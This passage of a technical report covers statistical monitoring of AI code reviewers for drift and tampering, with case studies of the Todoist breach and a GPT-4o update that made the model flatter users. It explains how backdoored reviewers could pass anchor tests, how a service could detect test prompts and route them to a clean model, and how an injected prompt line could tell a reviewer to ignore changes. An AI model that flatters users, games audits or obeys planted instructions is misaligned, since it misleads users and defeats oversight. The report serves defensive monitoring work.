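A cumulative sum chart subtracts an allowance of 7 from each week's error count, adds the result to a running sum, and raises the alarm when the sum reaches 6. The allowance lies between the 5 errors the team expects now and the 10 it would expect at an error rate of 20%. Weeks with 9, 8 and 10 errors give sums of 2, 3 and 6, so the alarm comes in the third week even though no week had 12 errors.

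The two charts have nearly the same false-alarm rate, but the cumulative sum takes half as long to catch a rise to 15%:

| Error rate on anchors | Average weeks to alarm, control chart | Average weeks to alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 310 | 300 |
| 15% | 16 | 8 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

### Why testing after every review causes false alarms

Both charts need strict limits because the team looks at them every week. The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test holds only if the team runs the test once, on a sample whose size it chose in advance.

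Suppose the team instead tests all the verdicts so far each time a new one arrives, and stops at the first significant result. Each test adds to the risk of a false alarm, though by less than a test on a separate sample would, because successive tests share most of their data. With ten evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with fifty it is about 32%. If the team keeps testing indefinitely, it will eventually get a false alarm. Because the team stops at the first alarm, it doesn't see the apparent change fade as more verdicts come in.

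### A running bet that the reviewer has changed

An e-process is a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed, and the team may check it after every anchor. The stake starts at 1. The team multiplies it by 2.8 when the reviewer's verdict on an anchor is wrong and by 0.8 when it is correct. The team raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If the reviewer still errs on 10% of anchors, the expected factor is

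0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.72 = 1

The bet is fair, so the expected stake stays at 1 however long it runs. If 1,000 teams with unchanged reviewers each stop when their stake reaches 20, their stakes still total 1,000 on average, so on average at most 50 teams, or 5%, can reach 20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which all e-processes satisfy, as *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) explains. The 5% limit covers the whole monitoring period, however often the team checks.

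If the error rate rises to 30%, the stake tends to grow. Each anchor changes its logarithm by an average of

0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the alarm typically comes after 3.0 / 0.153, or about 20 anchors. Here is one such run, in which the reviewer errs on anchors 3, 7, 9, 14, 17 and 20:

| After anchor | Errors so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 |
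| 3 | 1 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.57 |
| 9 | 3 | 5.75 |
| 13 | 3 | 2.36 |
| 14 | 4 | 6.60 |
| 17 | 5 | 11.83 |
| 19 | 5 | 7.57 |
| 20 | 6 | 21.19 |

With two errors in 20 anchors, which is what an unchanged reviewer would make on average, the stake would have ended at 0.14.

The factors compare how likely each verdict is at two error rates. An error is 2.8 times as likely at a rate of 28% as at 10%, and a correct verdict is 0.8 times as likely (72% against 90%). According to *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), such ratios maximize long-run growth when the starting rate is known exactly, and they lead to the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The team may use other factors, and may change them from one anchor to the next, as long as it fixes them before seeing the verdict and their expected value is at most 1 if the reviewer hasn't changed. A poor choice delays the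 alarm but does not increase the risk of a false one.

The delay can be long. At an error rate of 15%, factors of 2.8 and 0.8 make the stake shrink, so the alarm may never go off. Factors of 1.5 and 0.944 suit that rate better, but the alarm still takes about 245 anchors.

A long period without a change also makes the bet slower to detect a later one. During that period, most anchors multiply the stake by 0.8. The stake's expected value stays at 1 only because it grows very large in a few lucky runs. After 100 anchors without a change, the stake is typically below 0.0001. If the error rate then rises to 30%, the alarm takes about 84 more anchors, instead of the 20 it would take if the bet had just started.

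The team could reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls lower. This turns the bet into a cumulative-sum chart, since multiplying stakes is the same as adding their logarithms. The chart reacts quickly after a quiet year but no longer limits the lifetime risk of a false alarm. Alternatively, the team could start a new bet every month and sound the alarm if any stake reaches 240. Twelve such bets have a combined false-alarm risk of at most 12/240, or 5%, and each typically needs about 36 anchors to catch a rise to 30%.

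When the team knows the date of an update and needs only one answer, an ordinary test is often better. According to *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. In the example, the team could have the reviewer judge 25 anchors after the update and raise the alarm if it makes six or more errors. This test has a 3% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 30%. The e-process would catch the same rise within 25 anchors about 71% of the time.

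Bets can use new human verdicts instead of anchors. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a bet based on prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones. The team collects human verdicts one at a time until the evidence is strong enough.

### Telling a changed judge from changed work

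If an AI reviewer starts flagging more changes, it may have become stricter, or developers may be submitting worse code. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a way to tell these two explanations apart when the AI is judging chat answers or text summaries instead of code. Companies use such judges to score an AI product's output and send an alert when scores fall.

Li's main monitor tracks the scores of new answers. An extra monitor has the current judge rescore the anchors and compares those scores with human ratings collected before monitoring began. It tests whether the average gap has changed from its starting value, using one bet that the judge has become more lenient and another that it has become stricter. The chat data has five scoring criteria, each with two bets, for a total of ten. A bet raises an alarm only when its value reaches 100, which keeps the total false-alarm risk at or below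 10%.

A worse product can't affect the anchors, because they contain none of its new answers. The rule for interpreting alarms follows from this:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the rule reports no change.
- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor, or within a set waiting period after it, the rule reports a changed judge.
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor stays quiet through the waiting period, the rule reports changed work.

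If the judge and the product both change, the rule is designed to report only the change in the judge. The main monitor's alarm relies on the judge's scores, so the team can't trust the alarm until they have recalibrated the judge.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and ran each set-up 60 times. The featured version used 200 anchors and had the judge review one anchor for every five items. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The anchor monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The median delay on chat answers was 498 items, or about 100 anchor reviews.

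The 60 out of 60 is probably slightly too high. In a separate comparison that seems to count only alarms after the change, the figure is 58 of 60 (97%), so two alarms probably came before the change. Li also reports that the rule never attributed this version change to the product, but that was partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

In a harder test, Li made the judge stricter by telling the same model to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Scores fell, and the main monitor often raised an alarm too. On chat answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 with a waiting period of 300. On summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, the longer wait reduced these errors from 5 to 0. It delays reports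 of changed work but did not make the rule miss more changes.

Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor reviews. One was a rolling test at the 5% level, which compares the most recent reviews with the starting value each time a new one arrives. The other was Page–Hinkley, a cumulative-sum detector, with a threshold based on 60 separate streams without a change:

| Method | Chat: false alarms | Chat: version change caught | Summaries: false alarms | Summaries: version change caught |
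|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 3% | 83% |
| Rolling test | 75% | 73% | 67% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 3% | 40% |

The rolling test's 73% detection rate means little because the test raised alarms just as often when nothing had changed. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low but missed most of the version changes. Its results depend heavily on the allowance used in its cumulative sum, so a different setting might have worked better.

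### Too few anchors and hidden local changes

With 50 anchors and one anchor review for every 20 items, Li's method caught the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the main monitor raised its alarm about 300 items before the anchor monitor, and the rule now wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chat answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. Li reduced the number of anchors and the frequency of anchor reviews together, but the frequency probably mattered more, because this version had only 45 anchor reviews after the change, compared with 180 in the featured version.

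In another experiment, Li made the product worse in one area only, replacing creative-writing answers with less helpful ones that a cheaper AI judge still rated highly. The cheaper judge scored every item and the stronger judge scored a sample. When the main monitor pooled all topics, it never detected the problem, even with the stronger judge scoring 30% of items. When it used a separate bet for each topic and criterion, it detected the problem in about 70% of runs at the same sampling rate and in half of runs at 20%.

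That local change was in the work being judged. Li acknowledges that the anchor monitor is weaker when the judge itself changes on only one topic, because it pools all topics. This is a serious gap for code review. Suppose 10 of a team's 200 anchors lack a permission check, and an update makes the reviewer miss 6 of them instead of 1. Its overall error rate rises only from 10% to 12.5%, and the pooled bet with factors of 2.8 and 0.8 keeps shrinking.

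A separate bet on the permission-check anchors would typically reach 20 after about 6 reviews. If the team runs one such bet for each of ten kinds of defect, each bet has to reach 200 to keep the total false-alarm risk at 5%, which takes about 10 reviews. The team should draw equally from the ten groups, since a random draw from all 200 anchors would pick a permission-check anchor only once in 20 reviews.

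### What carries over to code review

Li's experiments didn't test code review. Some of the chat answers were about coding, but the judges gave graded scores instead of approving or flagging changes. The mathematics still applies, because the bets need only outcomes within a fixed range, and an error can count as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. The argument that new work can't affect the anchors also holds. The detection rates don't carry over, because they depend on how far an update moves the verdicts and how much each verdict reveals.

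For each code anchor, the team has to store the repository as it was when people settled the verdict, because the reviewer may read other files and a new permission check in one of them could change the right answer. The team should still use the reviewer's current instructions, since a change to them is one of the things it wants to detect. It should also bet on misses and false flags separately, because a reviewer that becomes more lenient misses more problems and raises fewer false flags, so its total number of errors might not change.

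Human verdicts can become outdated too. If the team adopts a stricter security standard, the reviewer may be right to reject an anchor that people once approved. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically, and the bet then needs a new starting value.

One anchor review for every five pull requests would add 400 reviews a month for the example team. At $3 each, the budget in the earlier benchmark, they would cost $1,200 a month. The median delay of 498 items in Li's chat experiment would be about a week for this team.

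### Weekly samples of new work

Anchors don't test the reviewer on kinds of work that appeared after the team chose the anchors. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that uses new work instead. An AI judge checks short explanations of why a subscriber might like a title. Each week, people rate about 300 explanations, including some that the judge rejected, with extra weight on newer titles.

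Kong and colleagues have at least three people rate each explanation and count the majority verdict as correct. They score the judge and each rater against that verdict, and raise an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. If the explanations are hard and the raters disagree more, the alert threshold drops, so that the judge doesn't trigger an alert just for struggling with cases that people also find difficult.

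No alert occurred during a five-week trial with tens of millions of subscribers. This is weak evidence that the judge was stable, because the limit can be very loose. If three raters score 86%, 90% and 94%, their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so a judge could fall from 92% to 83% without an alert. The rule is also applied to each week separately, like a control chart, so it could miss a small but lasting decline. Without an alert, the trial didn't test the process for retuning the judge.

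Reading the explanations revealed problems that the scores did not. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every requirement but were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the rating guidelines, which changes the standard for both the raters and the judge.

A code team could use the same method on a smaller scale. Three people can reasonably rate 300 one-sentence explanations, but giving 300 pull requests three 20-minute reviews each would take 300 hours a week.

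### Does the service still run the same model?

A team that uses a language model through an API (an interface for sending requests to a hosted model) can also test whether the model itself has changed by comparing its current answers with earlier ones or with those of a trusted copy. These tests don't need human verdicts.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether a service runs the same model as a trusted copy. Each is given 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and produces about ten continuations of each fragment. If the models are the same, the service's answers should resemble the trusted copy's as much as the trusted copy's answers resemble one another. The test measures this by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token. Its median power was 77.4% against hidden watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less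 precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

Later work showed the limits of comparing texts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to smaller quantised models, and its power stayed below 20%. With larger models, the test did little better than chance if only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version. Partial changes of this size do happen. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another method, summarised in *DiFR* (2025),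 compares each answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model, so the auditor needs the model's weights.

Some services also return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of several possible tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in return and compared the average log-probabilities at different times. On 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Model Equality Testing.

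The researchers then monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months. Like a very strict control chart, their test counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of them, so the share of false alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

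Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so the model always gives one of the answers instead of alternating. To find these prompts, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. The method detected small changes as well as log-probability tracking did, and it cost one-thirtieth as much as other text-only methods.

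The most recent test targets resellers that secretly replace one model with another. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a list of items such as numbers, letters or colours, 50 times for each of five lists. The test compares how often each option occurs, because this differs between models. For the four models in their cost analysis, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The auditor first has to collect 5,000 answers from a trusted service, which costs up to $0.96.

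| Test | What it needs | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 short texts and a reference | Under $1 per audit | 77.4% median power against quantisation and watermarks |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log-probabilities of one token | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUROC of 0.915 on very small changes |
| Choices from lists (Miao and colleagues) | 250 short answers and a reference | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct decisions on complete replacements |

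The performance figures are not comparable, because replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than adjusting it slightly.

Customers of a hosted code reviewer usually can't run any of these tests, since they see comments and verdicts on pull requests but can't send their own prompts to the model. They could adapt the idea of near-ties by adding borderline changes to the anchor set. Suppose the reviewer flags each of ten such changes about half the time. If the team has it review each one ten times, and the overall flag rate rises from 50% to 70%, the difference is four standard errors. That would be strong evidence that the reviewer has changed, but not that it has become better or worse.

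### A changed model need not be worse

Identity tests have the same limitation, because they are designed to detect any difference. Cai and colleagues found that quantised models often scored almost the same as the originals. Llama 3 70B, for example, answered 78.2% of questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice exam, and its quantised version 77.8%. However, the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4% to 15.2% when it was quantised.

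An audit can raise an alarm even when the model hasn't changed. Miao and colleagues kept the same model and changed only its settings or instructions. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral sentence to the instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. DeepSeek's model almost never passed after moderate changes, such as asking it to answer in lower case, though that request would probably have little effect on a code reviewer's verdicts.

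An identity test is therefore most useful as a small test for deciding when to run a larger one. The team can run it every hour and, when it indicates a change, have the reviewer judge the full anchor set and a batch of planted defects. A provider could also prove which model it runs by using a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can certify the software and weights inside it. In Cai and colleagues' test, using one reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3% under heavy load. But providers have to offer this option, and the certificate doesn't show whether the model is a good reviewer.

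### Stable anchors and hidden triggers

If none of the anchors contains a backdoor's trigger, a tampered reviewer can still err on 10% of them. The bet's expected factor then stays at 1, and adding more anchors of the same kind doesn't help detect the tampering.

An identity test has a better chance of detecting that someone has replaced a clean model with a backdoored one, because training tends to affect answers on unrelated subjects too. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code and could detect the difference from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. But an attacker can make a smaller change with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Every method that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared, including their own, had difficulty detecting this kind of change.

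These tests also compare the reviewer only with its own past or with a copy the team trusts. If the model already had the backdoor when the team recorded its reference answers, later answers will match them. The same is true if the backdoor is in the surrounding software and acts only when the trigger is present. A service that recognises the test prompts could also send them to the original model and use a different one for everything else.

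## What logs and incidents from deployed reviewers show

Even a team that never tests its AI reviewer has logs showing which changes the reviewer flagged, how developers responded, and which merged changes someone later had to undo or repair. These logs cover every pull request and take almost no effort to collect. But most of what they record depends on how people respond to the reviewer, and people respond differently once an AI does most of the reviewing.

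### A company that moved its reviews to AI

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling their output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them reached only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company closed the gap mostly with AI:

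| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer went on commenting in about three reviews a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many changes as before.

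Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. That share should have risen if these reviews had let many more defects through. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that reverts miss many defects and incidents.

The steady revert share is weaker evidence about the AI reviewer's miss rate, because the code changed as well. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and new models had come out that developers considered a large advance. If the newer code contained half as many defects and the reviews missed twice the share of them, the number of reverts per change would have stayed the same. Growth also lowers the revert share a little, because a revert usually undoes a change from an earlier month, when there were fewer pull requests. At this company's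 growth of roughly 9% a month, a one-month delay between a change and its revert makes the share look about 8% lower than it is.

The study also checked whether bug fixes were more common after AI-written pull requests. In the week after opening one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after opening other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem simply to have been busier. The comparison leaves out fixes by colleagues and defects that surfaced after two weeks, the longest period checked. It also can't show whether AI reviews miss more than human ones, because it compares AI-written changes with other changes, and both were about equally likely to get a human review.

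Human review has declined in only some settings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate dropped from about 50% to below 30%.

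### What suppliers publish about their own reviewers

Anthropic runs its own AI reviewer on nearly every internal pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reports findings in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50. Engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Only humans approve pull requests.

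The figure of less than 1% doesn't measure missed defects, because engineers see only what the reviewer reported. This is the verification bias described earlier. Engineers would mark the same findings as incorrect whether the reviewer caught 90% of defects or 10%. The figure may also understate the share of findings that are wrong, because wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking aren't counted.

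The number of comments is no better as a measure. GitHub's May 2025 update, which made Copilot write 80% more comments per pull request, could have raised the catch rate, the false-flag rate or both. Stories about individual catches show that a reviewer can find a particular bug, but they leave out bugs that everyone missed, because nobody knows to report them. Anthropic, for example, describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login for a production service, and the engineer admitted that they would not have caught it.

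Adam Yarger and Adam Rogal of the delivery company DoorDash, whose reviewer handles more than 10,000 pull requests in a typical week, use a more demanding standard. They check whether engineers change their code after a comment and whether teams keep the reviewer switched on (Yarger and Rogal, 2026). Both measures suit their aim of a reviewer that comments only when it has something useful to add, but a reviewer that leaves real defects unreported can also do well on both.

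### What a log would show if misses doubled

Suppose an update makes the example team's reviewer quieter. It drops its most doubtful flags, so it now flags 36 of the month's 60 defective changes instead of 48, and 60 sound changes instead of 194. The number of missed defects doubles from 12 to 24. Meanwhile, the share of changes that people read closely falls from 39% to 21%, like the share with human comments in the study by He and colleagues. The log might then look like this:

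| Monthly signal | Before | First month after | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that developers act on | 48 of 242 (20%) | 36 of 96 (38%) | about 3 to 5 points |
| Missed defects that people catch before merging | 2.3 | 2.5 | about 1.5 |
| Reverts | 40 | 44 | about 6 |
| Missed defects that surface after merging | 10 | 11 | about 3 |

The team would certainly notice that the number of flags had fallen from 242 to 96, but it would probably welcome the change.

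**Comments acted on.** The first row is based on the assumption that developers act on every correct flag and ignore the others. The figure is available within days, and it nearly doubles as the reviewer gets worse. It can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a deadline that makes developers ignore more comments or an AI coding agent that applies every suggestion automatically. Deference to the AI raises it too, because an unnecessary change made on the reviewer's advice looks the same in the log as a useful one. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments are valid. That offers some protection against false flags, but when the AI approves code, they have no comment to check.

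**Overrides.** People can overrule the AI by merging code it blocked or by objecting to code it approved. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems. Overrides of those blocks provide some evidence about false flags. Objections to approved changes are more useful because they may reveal a missed defect before the code is merged, but they depend on someone reading the change. Suppose the reviewer misses 12 defects a month, and people read 39% of the changes closely and find half of the missed defects in them. They catch 12 × 0.39 × 0.5, or 2.3 a month. If an update raises the misses to 24 and close reading falls to 21%, they catch 24 × 0.21 × 0.5, or 2.5. The number of overrides barely changes, even though the reviewer misses twice as many defects.

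People may find even fewer than the assumed half of the defects. In the same survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes to focus on. A model that overlooks a missing permission check will probably also omit the problem from its summary, and the person may never look at that code. A low number of overrides can therefore mean either that the AI is usually right or that people have stopped checking.

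A team can distinguish these explanations by hiding the AI's verdict from human reviewers on a random sample of changes. In the earlier example of reviewer B, people who had not seen its verdicts objected to 21 of the 185 changes it approved, or 11%. If they objected to only 5% when they could see the approval, the team would need to hide a little over 100 verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

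**Reverts.** Most reverts have nothing to do with the reviewer. Developers undo changes because a deployment failed or their plans changed. Suppose three of the team's 40 monthly reverts undo a serious defect that the reviewer missed. If misses double and people catch fewer of them, that number rises to about seven, but the increase is smaller than the ordinary variation in the monthly total. Many teams also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one, so the log shows no revert. Comparing reverts of AI-approved and human-approved changes also has the selection problem seen with Meta's RADAR.

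**Defects found later** reflect the miss rate most directly, but they are the slowest signal. Suppose every defect missed by both the AI reviewer and people before merging eventually surfaces, after three months on average. Before the update, about 10 surface each month. After it, the number rises to about 11 in the first month, 14 in the second and 16 in the third, so the team would need at least a few months to be confident of a change. The earlier test with 30 planted defects would usually detect this change as soon as the reviewer finished it.

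The count also rises if the team adopts better testing tools, because these find old defects too. Still, it is the only one of the four signals that regularly reveals what kinds of defects reach users. A team that traces each defect to the pull request that introduced it, and records the AI's verdict on that pull request, may notice after a few months that most of the defective pull requests the AI approved lacked a permission check.

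### The Todoist breach

In November 2026, an attacker's pull requests got past Doistbot, the AI code reviewer used by the makers of the to-do list app Todoist. Less than three weeks earlier, Prasad (2026), in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, had described Doistbot as a complement to human review that gives thorough, high-quality feedback. It carried out about 4,500 reviews a month at an average cost of less than $2 each.

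*Todoist Confirms Data Breach* (Faisal, 2026) gives the timeline from the company's incident report. At about 14:04 UTC on 22 November, the attacker used a stolen login for the system that stores the company's code. The attacker then changed workflows, the files that define a repository's automated tasks, to collect more logins. The next day, the attacker used one of these logins to get into an employee's account and then the company's cloud systems, and downloaded user records at about 12:45 UTC.

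The Todoist breach affected about 6% of users, whose email addresses and old password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) were in the file. TechRadar's *Todoist confirms data breach* puts the number at roughly three million people, based on Todoist's claim of more than 50 million users. The attacker had changed workflows in three repositories. Todoist reported that its investigation found no changes to the app's own code, as quoted in SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026).

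Security monitoring, not code review, exposed the breach by detecting an unexpected administrator account at 17:01 UTC on 23 November. This was almost 27 hours after the attacker first used the stolen login and more than four hours after the download.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*, chief executive Amir Salihefendić later disclosed, on 28 November, that the AI reviewer had treated the attacker's changes "like completely normal PRs", although it used some of the best models available. He said that its instructions had not done enough to make it look for data theft, and that the team had added a check for this on 24 November. The next day, he added that the reviewer was not the root flaw, because the pull requests came from a trusted developer's account.

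This was a real attack on the company, but the reviewer seems to have failed in an ordinary way. No published detail suggests that the attacker altered the model or its instructions. Salihefendić says the improved reviewer detects attempts to steal data. If it also flags the attacker's original pull requests, a gap in the instructions would be a more likely explanation than a backdoor, because a backdoored model would probably keep approving changes that contained its trigger.

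It is less clear how much the trusted account mattered. In the earlier experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the author's reputation changed the three commercial models' detection rates by less than 5 points. Todoist could run a paired test in which the old version of the reviewer judges the same pull requests under an unknown contributor's name. Salihefendić's remark that a junior developer would have raised the alarm is also untested, and a junior developer might have approved a workflow file change under a senior colleague's name too.

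A random audit would probably have missed the attack. If the attacker opened one pull request in each of the three repositories, and the company audited 100 of its 4,500 monthly reviews, the audit had about a 6.5% chance of including at least one of the three. It would also have had to happen within hours. Planted defects could have revealed the blind spot before the attack. It would have cost less than $60 to review thirty test changes that each send a login to an outside server, but someone would have had to think of that kind of flaw.

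The company could have required a second person to approve any change to a workflow file, whatever the AI's verdict. This rule could have helped even if nobody had foreseen the problem. The approval would have to come before the workflow runs, because GitHub can run a changed workflow on a developer's branch before anyone merges it.

The attacker may also have been close to being able to tamper with the reviewer. In the September 2025 version of Doistbot that Prasad describes, a repository could keep the reviewer's prompt in the same folder as its workflow files. Anyone who can change workflows in such a set-up can probably also add a sentence to the prompt telling the reviewer to ignore a certain kind of change. The company has since rebuilt Doistbot, so the prompt may no longer be there.

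### Faults and updates that changed a model

Doistbot is also an example of drift in a deployed code reviewer. The first version ran inside a copy of the repository and could read any file in it. To make the reviewer easier to install, the company rebuilt it as a service that received only the changed lines. Prasad calls the result a major regression, because Doistbot could no longer inspect other files, follow function calls between parts of the program or apply the repository's guidance reliably. The team wanted the model to apply the same standards as before, but had changed how it delivered context to the model. An anchor set could have revealed the problem if it had included changes that a reviewer can judge only by reading another file.

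The faults mentioned earlier that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were also drift. Anthropic described three separate infrastructure bugs in an account published that September. The most widespread began on 5 August, when some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic distributed requests made it far more common, and it affected 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on 4 September, a month after the bug began. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

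User complaints exposed the bugs. Anthropic's own tests had not detected them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints were hard to interpret because the bugs overlapped and affected different users at different rates.

A fault like this would have been hard to detect with an anchor set. Suppose a code reviewer normally gets 10% of anchors wrong, but 50% wrong when a request goes to a faulty server. The overall error rate is then 10.3% when 0.8% of requests are affected, and 16.4% when 16% are. The cumulative-sum chart described earlier takes about eight weeks to detect a rise to 15%, but Anthropic had started fixing the bug within a week of the peak. Testing each group of servers separately, which only the supplier can do, would have been much more sensitive, because the error rate on the faulty ones would have been 50% from the first day.

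Training can cause a model's behavior to drift, as it did with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. The update reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter them and endorse their doubtful ideas. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI, the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

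The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update.

The incident concerned a chatbot, but a supplier could make the same mistake with a code reviewer. Suppliers already collect signals similar to a thumbs-up, such as whether a developer acted on a comment. A reviewer trained to earn more of these signals might learn to avoid objections that developers dislike, including correct ones. A paired test before each update could catch part of this. The team would have the old and new versions judge the same defective changes, with and without a note from the change's author saying that the code is safe, and check whether the note influences the new version more.

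### Tampering, and incidents that nobody reports

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of tampering with the model behind a deployed code reviewer. Researchers built all the backdoored models described earlier for their own experiments. A weakness in a supplier's service is a more ordinary way for an attacker to compromise a reviewer. Qodo, which sells an AI code reviewer, disclosed that outside researchers had found a flaw that could let an attacker run code remotely under specific conditions. The company had no indication that anyone had exploited it. Depending on where such code runs, an attacker might be able to change the reviewer's instructions or verdicts without altering the model.

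The lack of a confirmed case among deployed reviewers is weak evidence of how common tampering is. If auditors had inspected 1,000 deployed reviewers with a reliable method and found no tampering, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at 0.3%. Incident reports don't provide such a limit because they don't record how many reviewers anyone has inspected or how thoroughly.

A skew appears in an incident report only if someone notices its effects, traces them to the reviewer and publishes the result. Users easily noticed the problems in the Claude and GPT-4o incidents because they could see odd characters or excessive praise in the answers, whereas a wrong approval looks the same as a right one. At Todoist, people noticed because the attacker created an administrator account, which a more careful attacker might not have done.

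The other two steps also filter out cases. If a missed permission check leads to a data leak, the company will probably describe it as a bug in its code and may never ask why the reviewer approved it. Todoist's initial incident report did not mention the reviewer's approval, according to Faisal. The public learned of it only because the chief executive discussed it online four days after the report appeared. Tampering can look exactly like an ordinary miss, so even a company that examines the reviewer may stop once it finds a plausible innocent explanation.

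Public incidents underrepresent reviewers that are too lenient, the kind an attacker needs to get bad code merged. Suppose ten reviewers have become too strict and ten too lenient. Companies notice eight of the strict ones because developers complain about unjustified flags, but they have only a 5% chance of noticing each lenient one, which gives half a case on average. If companies publish the same share of the cases they notice from each group, the public record will contain 16 strict reviewers for every lenient one.
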